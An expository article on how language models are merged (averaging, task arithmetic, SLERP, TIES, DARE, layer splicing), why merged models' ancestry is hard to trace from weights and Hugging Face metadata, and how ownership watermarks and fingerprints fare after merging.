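# Attributing ancestry in merged and multi-parent language models

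## How merging combines the weights of several models

A merged language model has weights computed or copied from two or more existing models, usually without further training. Merging takes little computation, needs little or no data and often requires no graphics processor. Averaging several models produces one that takes no more computation to run than any one of them. Merging has also made it harder to tell where a given model came from, because someone who publishes a merge may name all, some or none of the source models. An owner whose licence forbids reuse may have good reason to want to know, as may a regulator looking for copies of a controlled model, meaning one whose copying or reuse is restricted by a law, licence or agreement. A lineage test is any procedure for judging whether one model descends from another or shares an ancestor with it. Merges are hard to test this way because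 they have several ancestors at once.

### Weights, base models and task vectors

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Even small models now have billions of them, arranged in layers that each transform the output of the one before. The model's architecture fixes how many weights there are and where each one goes. The weights of two models with the same architecture therefore correspond position by position, which makes it possible to add or average them.

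A base model is one that a developer has trained from random starting weights, at great expense. A fine-tune is a model that someone makes by training a base model further on a smaller body of data, for instance on mathematics problems or polite conversation. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave a name to the difference between the two. A task vector is the fine-tune's weights minus the base model's weights:

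τ = θ(fine-tune) − θ(base)

Here θ is the full list of a model's weights. The entries of τ are usually tiny. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that ordinary fine-tuning typically changes a weight by no more than 0.002.

A model with four weights is enough to show most of what follows. The changes below are about ten times larger than real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable.

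| Model | Weights | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1.00, -0.50, 0.20, 0.80) | none |
| A | (1.02, -0.50, 0.18, 0.80) | (0.02, 0, -0.02, 0) |
| B | (1.00, -0.48, 0.20, 0.82) | (0, 0.02, 0, 0.02) |
| C | (1.02, -0.50, 0.22, 0.80) | (0.02, 0, 0.02, 0) |

A and B are the parents, the models whose weights go directly into the merge. C is a sibling, a model fine-tuned from the same base but not used in the merge.

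The three task vectors are orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply any two of them entry by entry and add up the products, the total is zero. This is a simplification. In real image models, Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal, with exceptions where the tasks were similar, such as two datasets of handwritten and photographed digits. They suspected that this is why people can add task vectors together without one interfering with another.

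### Averaging and task arithmetic

The simplest merge is an average. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned the same image model many times with different training settings and then, instead of keeping the best run and throwing away the rest, averaged the weights. With n models the uniform soup is

θ(merge) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

They also tried a greedy soup. It starts from the most accurate model and goes down the ranking, keeping each further model only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. Out of 72 fine-tunes of the image model CLIP, the best single one scored 80.38% on the ImageNet benchmark, the uniform soup 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. The gain is modest, but it came without any extra cost at run time. (A model that the greedy procedure tries and rejects is not a parent, however closely it resembles the models that got in.)

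Nothing requires equal proportions. In a weighted average each parent gets a coefficient, its share, and the shares add up to one:

θ(merge) = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ

Merging A and B at shares of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.7 × 1.02 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 1.014 for the first weight. Doing the same for the other three produces (1.014, -0.494, 0.186, 0.806).

Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, starts from the base and adds scaled task vectors:

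θ(merge) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

For A and B at 0.7 and 0.3, this yields the same four numbers. Cong, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Have You Merged My Model?* that when two parents' shares sum to one, the base cancels and task arithmetic reduces to weighted averaging. Otherwise, the base remains, with a coefficient of one minus the sum of the shares. With two parents at 0.4 each, that coefficient is 0.2. With two parents at 1.0 each, it is minus one, and the merged weights are (1.02, -0.48, 0.18, 0.82), with both sets of changes at full strength.

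Shares can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. The proportion of toxic outputs dropped from 4.8% to 0.8%, with fluency almost unchanged. The toxic fine-tune is a parent of the cleaned-up model because its weights went into the formula, but this would be hard to guess from the model's behaviour.

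A model's share in a merge measures its contribution to the weights, which can differ greatly from its contribution to the merged model's abilities. Cong and colleagues merged Llama-2-7B-chat, which refused 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with WizardMath-7B, which refused 22%. With task arithmetic, a share of 0.1 for the chat model produced a merge that refused 12%, fewer than either parent. With another method, TIES, the same nominal share produced a merge that refused 60%. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 50 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two methods.

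### SLERP, TIES and DARE

Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, in the way that the midpoint of a chord lies inside the circle. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, avoids this by moving along the arc. Ken Shoemake introduced it in 1985 for computer animation, and people who merge models later borrowed it. If Ω is the angle between the two parents' weights and α is the second parent's share,

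θ(merge) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

The formula takes two models at a time, and in practice people apply it layer by layer, according to the survey by Song and Zheng (2026), *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

SLERP and the plain weighted average give nearly the same result for closely related models. The angle between A and B is about 1.6 degrees, and at that angle the two methods agree to three decimal places. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, the paper on the open-source toolkit mergekit, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) merged a medical fine-tune of Llama 2 with the Llama 2 chat model. They reported that SLERP seemed to do best on medical questions, but its lead over linear interpolation on the three medical benchmarks was only 0.10, 0.26 and 0 percentage points.

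TIES deals with a different problem. Fine-tunes often disagree about which way a weight should move, and averaging then cancels both changes. Many of the changes are also noise. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found that a fine-tune performed about as well when they kept only the largest 20% of its changes and reset the others to zero. Their method has three steps, which give it its name (trim, elect sign and merge):

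1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the top k% of entries by size and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect signs. For each weight, add up the trimmed changes from all the parents. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign. Multiply the resulting vector by a scaling factor λ and add it to the base.

Song and Zheng describe the election as majority voting, which is slightly misleading because each change is weighted by its size. Suppose three parents change a weight by +0.03, -0.01 and -0.01. Two of the three lower it, but the changes sum to +0.01, so the merge chooses the positive sign and applies the full +0.03. A plain average would change the weight by about +0.003.

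This makes a parent's share hard to define in a TIES merge, because its effective coefficient differs from one weight to the next. The coefficient is λ where only that parent's change survives, half of that where one other parent agrees, and zero where the vote goes against it. A and B never change the same weight, so TIES with λ = 1 and no trimming of their non-zero entries gives (1.02, -0.48, 0.18, 0.82), the same as adding both task vectors in full. Users can give some parents more influence in the vote, as Cong and colleagues did, but a weak parent's change still prevails on any weight that no other parent changed much. This is probably why a share of 0.1 had such a large effect in their experiment.

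DARE, short for "drop and rescale", randomly sets entries of the task vectors to zero before one of the other methods combines them. Yu and colleagues drop each entry with probability p and multiply the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, A's task vector might become (0.04, 0, 0, 0), where the first change has doubled and the second has been dropped. Rescaling keeps each entry's expected value the same, because an entry of size d is kept with probability 1 − p and then has size d/(1 − p). A layer that adds up thousands of these contributions therefore gives nearly the same output as before.

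Removing 90% of the changes left WizardMath-7B's internal representations with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction). Without the rescaling step, the similarity fell to about 0.68. WizardMath-70B tolerated the removal of 99% of the changes, but the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions did not.

DARE works only if the task vector is measured from the right starting point. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tune of a Code Llama model, and Code Llama is Llama 2 with another 500 billion tokens of training, mostly on code. Yu and colleagues found that many of WizardCoder's weights differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, but that they usually differed from Code Llama's by no more than 0.0002. Dropping just 10% of the changes measured from Llama 2 took the model's score on the HumanEval programming benchmark from 63.41 to zero. Using task vectors correctly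 therefore requires knowing a model's immediate ancestor, not just its family.

### Layer splicing

Layer splicing copies weights, whereas all the methods so far blend them. For example, someone might stack layers 1 to 20 from one model and layers 11 to 32 from another, which gives a model deeper than either parent. This method is called "passthrough" in mergekit and frankenmerging among hobbyists. Goddard and colleagues cite Goliath-120b as a popular model made this way, and note that the same operation is the first step of the recipe for SOLAR-10.7B. A related mergekit script copies parts of several models side by side and adds a router that sends each token to some of those parts.

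Each copied layer in a spliced model comes wholly from one parent, so the model's ancestry is naturally described by a map of which parent supplied each layer. An overall share for each parent would not be meaningful. The map may not cover every part of the model. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool built on mergekit, reports that passthrough handles only the transformer layers. It leaves out the token embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the prediction head, which turns the last layer's output into probabilities. The embeddings and head need not come from the parent that supplied most of the layers.

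### Why the parents normally share a base model

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a useless model. It works for fine-tunes of the same base model because their weights are still close to the base model's. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. If each possible setting of the weights is a location in a landscape, and the loss is the height there, fine-tunes of one base tend to end up in the same valley. Song and Zheng define the loss barrier between two models as the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, minus the loss of the worse model. If the barrier is about zero, any weighted average of the two is a working model.

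They also give a bound for the midpoint:

loss(average) − average of the two losses ≤ (K/8) × (distance between the models)²

K is a limit on how sharply the landscape curves. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the models, so a pair ten times as far apart has a bound a hundred times as high. Because the bound is only an upper limit on the damage, it cannot prove that a distant pair will fail, but distant pairs generally do. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpolating between networks with entirely separate training histories led to a catastrophic drop in accuracy.

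Distance is one obstacle to merging. Another is that the units inside a layer have no natural order, as Crisostomi's doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (2026) explains. Swapping two units, and the next layer's connections to match, doesn't change what the network computes. For example, a network might have two hidden units, each of which passes on its value if positive and zero otherwise. Unit one has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and unit two has -1 and 4. An input of 2 gives an output of 12, and an input of -2 gives 8. A second network with the same units in the opposite order gives the same outputs. But averaging the two networks gives both units an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 3.5, which changes the outputs to 7 and 0.

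A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and nothing causes independent training runs to arrive at the same one. Fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem because each unit starts with the role it had in the base model and tends to keep it.

Researchers have tried to repair the mismatch. Git Re-Basin, a method from 2022, searches for a reordering of one network's units that aligns them with the other's, and REPAIR then corrects the scale of the internal signals. Goddard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such techniques were used far less than ordinary merging, and Crisostomi still describes merges of fine-tunes from a common base as by far the most common kind in the open-source community. A working merge made by averaging therefore probably has parents that were fine-tuned from the same base model. This narrows the search to one family, but the candidates within it are similar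 and so harder to tell apart.

### Three questions about ancestry

Without merging, model ancestry forms a tree, because each fine-tune has one parent. A base model can have many fine-tunes, and those can have fine-tunes of their own. A merged model has two or more parents, so the tree becomes a directed graph in which lines that split at the base can meet again.

Suppose someone takes the 0.7/0.3 merge of A and B and averages it equally with A. A contributes 0.35 through the first merge and 0.5 directly, for a total of 0.85, and B contributes 0.15. Merging A and B once at 0.85 and 0.15 gives the same weights, apart from rounding, so you can't tell from the weights alone whether there were one or two steps.

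Three separate questions remain: which family the merge belongs to, which particular models were its parents, and what share each parent contributed.

In the toy example, the family is the easiest part of the ancestry to identify. No weight of the merge (1.014, -0.494, 0.186, 0.806) differs from the base by more than 0.014, and we would not expect an independently trained model to be anywhere near that close. But every member of the family is roughly as close. C contributed nothing to the merge, yet three of its four weights match A's.

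Overall closeness is a poor guide for telling a merge's parents from its other relatives. In straight-line distance, the merge is 0.012 from A, 0.022 from the base and 0.028 from B, so the base looks like a better match than B, which is an actual parent. A tester also needs the right models to compare with the merge. This set of possible parents, called the candidate list, can be long in real model families. Ilharco and colleagues counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of a single BERT base model on the Hugging Face model-sharing site in 2022.

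Determining each parent's share is the most demanding part of attribution. It requires identifying the parents first, and a share has a clear meaning only for some merging methods. In an average, each parent has a single share. In a TIES merge, the share varies from weight to weight, and in a splice, the answer is a list of the layers taken from each parent. A licence dispute might require only the parents' identities, while a rule that exempted small contributions would also require their shares.

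How much a tester can learn about any of these depends on access. In white-box testing, the tester has the model's weights, for example because the developer has published the files. In black-box testing, the tester sends prompts and studies only the outputs, which sometimes include the probabilities of individual tokens. With the toy model, a white-box tester can read 1.014 from the file and compare it with the 1.02 in A. A black-box tester has to infer ancestry from any traces those small differences leave in the outputs.

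## The merging boom and its incomplete records

Identifying a merge's parents requires a list of candidates, and the easiest place to get one is the publisher's documentation, which for most open models is a page on Hugging Face. Merges are probably better documented there than ordinary fine-tunes, because popular merging software lists the parents automatically. But publishers can omit or change this information, nobody checks it, and a page that names the parents may not name the grandparents.

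### Mergekit and the leaderboard

The main tool of the boom was mergekit. When Goddard and colleagues described it in March 2024, people had already used it to merge thousands of models. The user writes a short text file, or recipe, that names the parents, the method and settings such as each parent's share. This takes no programming, and the developers wanted people to share and alter each other's recipes. Mergekit loads only the blocks of weights it needs for each operation, so it can run on a laptop with little memory and no graphics processor. The developers also put up a web page where users could upload a recipe and enter a Hugging Face access token, and the finished model went straight to their account.

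Hobbyists often merged descendants of Mistral-7B, a small open model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found 17,500 models connected to Mistral-7B through documented links (*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, 2025).

People who merged models competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face published each model's scores on six benchmarks and their average. Song and Zheng report that merges reached the top ranks. A merge costs almost nothing to make, so a hobbyist could try many recipes and publish whichever scored best.

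Some people automated merging. Labonne's *LlamaBarcenas-7B* is an automated merge of the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B, at a weight of 0.5, with one of his own fine-tunes, at 0.05. The model has "7B" in its name, although its parents have eight billion parameters each.

People soon began merging models that were already merges. Maxime Labonne, who publishes as mlabonne, uploaded a merge called Monarch-7B on 13 February 2024, according to the commit history of *Monarch-7B*. By the next day, according to the date in the hosting company Featherless' catalogue entry, *OgnoMonarch-7B* (2024), another user had merged Monarch-7B with OGNO-7B. A third user, jsfs11, combined the same two models with one more in *RandomMergeWEIGHTEDv2-7B-DARETIES*.

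Merges also attracted users. In the Model Atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues measured a model's influence by adding its own downloads to those of all its descendants. They found that merged language models scored about 30% higher on average than siblings that were not merges. They warn that this doesn't show that merging caused the difference, because people may choose to merge models that are already popular.

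### From AlphaMonarch back to Mistral-7B

One of the better-documented lines from this period ends in AlphaMonarch-7B, also by Labonne. In *Create model card*, NoThankYou1 submitted a copy of its model card, the text that describes a model. There Labonne describes AlphaMonarch as a fine-tune of NeuralMonarch-7B. He made it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.

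The evidence for the next link back is weaker. PromptLayer's *NeuralMonarch-7B*, a third-party catalogue entry, states that Labonne trained NeuralMonarch from Monarch-7B. The AlphaMonarch card is consistent with this, because Labonne lists the same three merged models there as for Monarch.

Monarch-7B itself has a full recipe on Hugging Face's *Monarch-7B* page. The recipe uses DARE-TIES, which randomly drops changes as in DARE and then combines the rest by the TIES vote. It takes Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the starting point for the task vectors.

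| Parent of Monarch-7B | Weight | Fraction of changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| OmniTruthyBeagle-7B-v0 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| NeuBeagle-7B | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Labonne gives the random seed, which determines which changes the DARE step drops. With the same parents and the same version of the software, others should be able to rebuild the model. Few fine-tunes come with that much information. Researchers who try to recover each parent's share from a merged model's weights have since checked their results against recipes of this kind.

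The documentation is sparser further back in the lineage. mlabonne tagged neither *OmniTruthyBeagle-7B-v0* nor *NeuralOmniBeagle-7B* as a merge, but the latter's name strongly suggests that it is a fine-tune of OmniBeagle-7B, which is a merge. The *OmniBeagle-7B* page on Hugging Face lists its parents as BeagleSempra-7B, BeagSake-7B and WestBeagle-7B, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35. These add up to 1.10, which in plain task arithmetic would give the base model a coefficient of -0.10.

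OmniTruthyBeagle may well descend from OmniBeagle too. If so, two of Monarch's three parents are siblings, and both inherit weights from the same three earlier models. All six names contain some form of "Beagle", so the lines may have split and rejoined more than once, though names are weak evidence. Still, a tester who compared Monarch with BeagSake, for example, should expect some resemblance even though BeagSake was not a direct parent.

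The word "merge" was used loosely. In the model card *AlphaMonarch-7B*, Labonne calls the model both a "DPO merge" and one of the best "non-merge" 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Labonne also gave it the site's "Merge" tag. Both descriptions are defensible because the last step was fine-tuning and an earlier step was merging. A leaderboard filter that checks only the last step will miss an earlier merge.

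The merge can disappear from the metadata after one generation. Hugging Face's *AlphaMonarch-laser* page describes another fine-tune of NeuralMonarch-7B. Its metadata lists NeuralMonarch as the only base model and has no merge tag, so someone who read only the metadata would take the model for an ordinary fine-tune with one parent. That is accurate for the last step, but at least three other models contributed weights.

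### What Hugging Face records

A Hugging Face model card is a text file with structured metadata at the top. An optional field, base_model, lists the model or models that the new one derives from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) explains that the site's tags also distinguish fine-tunes, merges, adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model) and quantisations (copies with less precise numbers, to save memory). The site shows these links in a "Model tree" panel. The panel on the *NeuralHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* page traces that model back to Mistral-7B-v0.1.

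The field name `base_model` is confusing for merges. In Monarch's metadata, it lists the three parents, but in the recipe further down the same card, it refers to Mistral-7B-v0.1, the model that mergekit subtracts to get the task vectors. The parents' proportions appear only in the recipe, so a program that collects only the metadata misses them.

Hugging Face doesn't check a model's declared lineage against its weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the lineage graph as "almost entirely on the honor system" and notes that Hugging Face once asked volunteers to fill in missing metadata by hand. Mergekit writes a model card automatically, but according to its GitHub documentation, users can edit the card even after uploading the model, so a publisher could easily delete a parent's name.

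Most of the gaps probably come from carelessness or age. The author's merge recipe on Hugging Face's *group1-o* page gives the base model as a folder path on the machine that ran the merge. The path happens to contain the name and exact version of a Hugging Face model, so a person can identify the base, but software that follows links would need a special rule to do so.

Parent models can also disappear from the site. In the Model Atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 source models and found that 1,612 of them, nearly 5%, were gone. The missing model with the most broken references, 3,038, was a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A tester can include a deleted parent among the candidates only if someone has kept a copy.

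### How many models name a parent

The most widely repeated figure is that 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) reported it in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, after analysing over 800,000 models. About 36% had no model card. They used Llama 3 to read the remaining 510,000 cards and found no useful information about ancestry in about 35% of them. Together, these two groups make up roughly 60% of the models.

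But not all of the other 40% named a parent. Many cards gave only the original base model and skipped the steps in between. The researchers read 500 random cards and estimated that fewer than half of the "informative" ones named the direct parent. By that estimate, at most about 165,000 models, or one in five, have a card that names their direct parent.

| Source | Models | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
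| Horwitz and colleagues, 2024 | over 800,000 | Llama 3 read the cards, with a manual sample | about 60% had no useful ancestry information; at most about 20% named the direct parent |
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2025 | about 1.3 million | metadata, partly corrected by hand | under 30% named a parent |
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | 1.86 million | metadata and cards from Hugging Face's programming interface | 67% had a card |
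| Bin Adil and Aamir, July 2026 | 2.9 million hosted | no new count | repeats the 60% figure |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from different methods, so the apparent rise from 20% to 30% may not be a real improvement. Bin Adil and Aamir took the 2026 figure from the earlier work, when the site had less than half as many models. The site has since grown to 2.9 million repositories, and the share of those that name a parent could have risen or fallen.

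Even when a model has a card, the card may not be useful. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that around 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

Laufer and colleagues describe merges as considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. The Model Atlas paper found them about 35 times as common among language models as among computer vision models. Language models also have longer lineages. More than 96% of the vision models in the atlas were one step from their base model, compared with 55% of the language models, and over 5% of the language models were at least five steps away.

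These counts depend on what publishers chose to disclose. A merge with no listed parents looks unrelated to any other model, and one with a single listed parent looks like a fine-tune. The true number of merges is therefore higher than the documented number by an unknown amount.

Laufer and colleagues also raise the possibility that merging will eventually join nearly all the separate families on Hugging Face into one connected graph. Most merges still combine fine-tunes of one base model, but a modest number of links between families would be enough to make it less useful to ask which family a model in the documented graph belongs to.

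### Licences and inherited training data

Missing ancestry matters most where the parent's licence sets conditions. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 parent-child links and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. When the child of a model under Google's Gemma licence had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence forbids some uses, which Apache 2.0 and MIT do not, and it requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Some of these changes may therefore breach the parent's terms. The researchers suggest that developers feel the pressure to be open more strongly than they fear legal enforcement.

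The parents of a merge may have conflicting licence terms. Monarch has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, while two of its parents, OmniTruthyBeagle and NeuralOmniBeagle, have a version of the licence that allows it. Labonne doesn't explain the difference on the Monarch card, but the merge is at least stricter than those two parents. OmniBeagle also forbids commercial use. If NeuralOmniBeagle really is a fine-tune of OmniBeagle, the restriction disappeared for one generation and came back in the next. A company that checked only NeuralOmniBeagle's page would not have learned about OmniBeagle's restriction.

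Ancestry also affects how to read a benchmark score. A merge inherits the effects of its ancestors' training data, so if one ancestor trained on test questions, its descendants may get inflated scores without their makers knowing. Labonne's results for Monarch show why this is hard to judge from outside. Its average on a set of four benchmarks was 62.68, compared with 52.42 for OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an earlier Mistral fine-tune. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, accounted for about 60% of that gain:

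| Benchmark | OpenHermes-2.5 | Monarch-7B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 42.75 | 45.48 | 2.73 |
| GPT4All | 72.99 | 77.07 | 4.08 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.99 | 78.04 | 25.05 |
| Bigbench | 40.94 | 50.14 | 9.20 |

Deliberate training for truthfulness could produce this pattern, as could accidental exposure to the test or similar text, so the pattern is not evidence of cheating. Distinguishing these explanations would require the training data of every ancestor, and the public record of Monarch's ancestors is already incomplete two generations back.

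Public disputes about ancestry have tended to involve simpler cases. Bin Adil and Aamir list three. In June 2024, people showed that the Llama3-V project had substantially copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, comparisons of weights undermined the claims made for a fine-tune called Reflection-70B. In July 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. Although none of these disputes was about a merge, each still required manual analysis.

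### Recovering family trees from the weights

If the cards are unreliable, the weights may still reveal who descended from whom. Horwitz and colleagues developed an early method for this in 2024, which they called MoTHer, for Model Tree Heritage Recovery. It takes a collection of models and tries to reconstruct the whole family tree, in four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of models. For ordinary fine-tunes, this is the straight-line distance between their weights in each layer, averaged over the layers.
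2. Group the models into families. Models from different bases are much further apart than relatives are.
3. Work out which of two related models came first.
4. Within each family, find the set of parent-to-child links that reaches every model at the lowest total cost. Distance adds to the cost, and so does a link that seems to point the wrong way.

The first step works because each round of fine-tuning moves the weights a little further. In a test family of 21 models, the correlation between weight distance and the number of steps between two models was 0.99.

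Distance is the same in both directions, so the third step needs something else. MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For a layer with weights w and mean μ, it is

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

where E means the average over the layer. The method adds this up over layers. The researchers found that the total tends to rise while a developer trains a base model and fall during fine-tuning. Of two related fine-tunes, the one with the higher total is therefore probably the ancestor. The user has to tell the program which kind of training took place, and also how many families there are.

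MoTHer perfectly separated the families in a purpose-built collection of image models and recovered 94% of the links among the fully fine-tuned ones. It recovered 79% of the links in a deeper family of 121 models, and all but one among five public versions of Stable Diffusion. But these were mostly tidy families that the researchers had trained themselves, and none included a language model.

Real repositories were much harder. For the Model Atlas, Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on three families from Hugging Face and compared it with a new procedure:

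| Family | MoTHer | Model Atlas procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

In the Llama family, MoTHer did worse than simply assigning every model to the most popular parent, which got 25% right.

Most of the new procedure's rules come from regularities in how people use the site. Parents nearly always have earlier upload dates than their children (99.73% of documented pairs), so dates can replace kurtosis. Quantised models almost never have children, so the procedure doesn't consider them as parents. It also tries to distinguish successive snapshots of one training run, each the parent of the next, from sibling models trained with different settings. To save time, it compares only 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model.

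### Why merges don't fit in a tree

MoTHer assigns exactly one parent to every model except the base. A merged model has at least two, so MoTHer must miss at least one true link, however good the distance measurements are.

The other links can also be wrong. An equal average of models A and B from the four-weight example is (1.01, -0.49, 0.19, 0.81), which is exactly 0.020 from A, B and the base. A and B are each 0.028 from the base. The tree with the shortest total length therefore runs from the base to the merge, and from the merge to A and B. A method that used only distance would wrongly identify the merge as the parent of A and B.

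Kurtosis might correct this, and upload dates normally would, since A and B would have appeared first. But even with A and B in the right place, the merge is still equally far from A, B and the base. The program has to choose one of them, and any choice would be incomplete.

Horwitz and colleagues knew about this problem and tried a small experiment on it. They averaged each pair of three unrelated image models, then fine-tuned five models from each original and from each average. To find the parents of a merged model, they compared its weights with the average weights of each original group. They identified both parents correctly every time:

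| Merge | Similarity to ImageNet model | Similarity to DINO | Similarity to MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet + DINO | 0.976 | 0.192 | -0.001 |
| ImageNet + MAE | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.524 |
| DINO + MAE | -0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

(The scores are cosine similarities, so 0 means unrelated.)

This problem was much easier than the usual one. The three original models had separate bases, so any model that was not a parent scored almost exactly zero. Most merges of language models combine fine-tunes of a single base, so every sibling would score close to 1. The candidate list also had only three models, including both parents.

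The table also shows that a parent's share of a merge can't be read from its similarity score. Every parent had a share of one half, but the scores for the first merge were 0.976 and 0.192. This is probably because the ImageNet model's weights are about five times as large overall as the other parent's, so they dominate the direction of the average.

The Model Atlas procedure allows several parents, but it gets them from the model card. If the card lists a merge's parents, the program copies them into the graph without making a prediction. Otherwise, the published algorithm picks a single parent from among the closest models, as it would for a fine-tune. Without the procedure's special treatment of merges, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points for Qwen, 3.8 for Llama and 0.3 for Stable Diffusion. The test families came from documented links, so we can learn little from the accuracy figures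 about merges whose makers left the parents out. Horwitz and colleagues listed models with several parents as a largely unexplored problem in 2025, and Bin Adil and Aamir still described undocumented merges as an unresolved failure of both methods in July 2026.

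## Ownership marks tested on merged models, from 2024

An owner who can't rely on other people's model cards can prepare before releasing anything. An embedded mark is a watermark or a secret prompt-and-response pair that the owner puts into a model before release. To check a suspect model later, the owner sends the secret prompt and looks for the response, which takes only black-box access. (Most papers call these marks "fingerprints", but they differ from intrinsic fingerprints, which are traits a model has from its ordinary training.)

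Ownership marks are useful for tracing a merged model's parents because sibling models don't share them. If model A carries a mark and model C doesn't, finding the mark in a merge points to A, however similar A and C are otherwise. But merging can change nearly every weight at once, and most early marks only had to survive fine-tuning.

### The first test, on Llama-2-7B-chat and WizardMath

In 2024, Cong and colleagues carried out the first study of ownership marks in merged models. They marked Llama-2-7B-chat and merged it with an unmarked WizardMath-7B, using task arithmetic and TIES, each with and without DARE. They tested nine values for the marked parent's share, from 0.1 to 0.9. The two parents' shares always added up to one, so task arithmetic amounted to a weighted average.

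The quantisation watermark, one of two marks tested, relies on rounding. People often round a model's weights to eight-bit integers to save memory, and many slightly different weights round to the same integer. The owner trains the full-precision model to reply "You have activated the watermark", but keeps every weight close enough to its old value that it still rounds to the same integer. The rounded model therefore behaves normally. The full-precision model gave the watermark reply to 98% of 200 test prompts.

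The instructional fingerprint is a small set of secret prompts made of rare words. The owner fine-tunes the model to answer them with one fixed, unlikely response, such as the Japanese word for hedgehog. The marked model gave the right response to all eight test prompts. It scored two questions out of 50 lower than the unmarked model on both refusals and mathematics.

The table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced the marked response after merging.

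| Mark and merging method | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 43.5 |
| Watermark, DARE and task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 41.5 |
| Watermark, TIES | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 17.5 |
| Watermark, DARE and TIES | 1.6 | 58.5 | 86.5 | 97 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 99 | 100 |
| Fingerprint, task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
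| Fingerprint, DARE and task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 50 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Fingerprint, TIES | 50 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fingerprint, DARE and TIES | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cong and colleagues concentrated on merges that kept at least 70% of each parent's speciality, because an owner loses little if a mark disappears only from useless merges. The chat model's speciality was refusing forbidden requests, and WizardMath's was solving school mathematics problems.

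Six of the watermarked merges met that standard. The highest detection rate among them was 22.5%, for TIES at a share of 0.9. The researchers concluded that merging had broken the watermark because every rate was below 50%. That threshold seems too strict. At a rate of 22.5%, about 45 of 200 replies contain a sentence that the unmarked chat model never produced, which would be strong evidence of copying. The more serious problem is that the watermark is designed to disappear when someone runs the model in eight-bit form, as many hosts do.

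The near-perfect rates for DARE with TIES are misleading. Most of those merges were useless because they answered almost every prompt, including the mathematics problems, with the watermark sentence. Cong and colleagues attribute this to DARE's rescaling step, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DARE with task arithmetic also rescales, and there the watermark was gone at a share of 0.6.

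The instructional fingerprint did better. Four merges in the table met the usefulness standard, and all of them gave the marked response to every prompt. All four used TIES, three of them with DARE. None of the task arithmetic merges met the standard, although the one at a share of 0.7 missed by a single mathematics question. The claim that the fingerprint survives in useful merges therefore rests on only four cases. These provide little evidence about plain averaging, where detection fell from 100% at a share of 0.6 to zero at 0.3.

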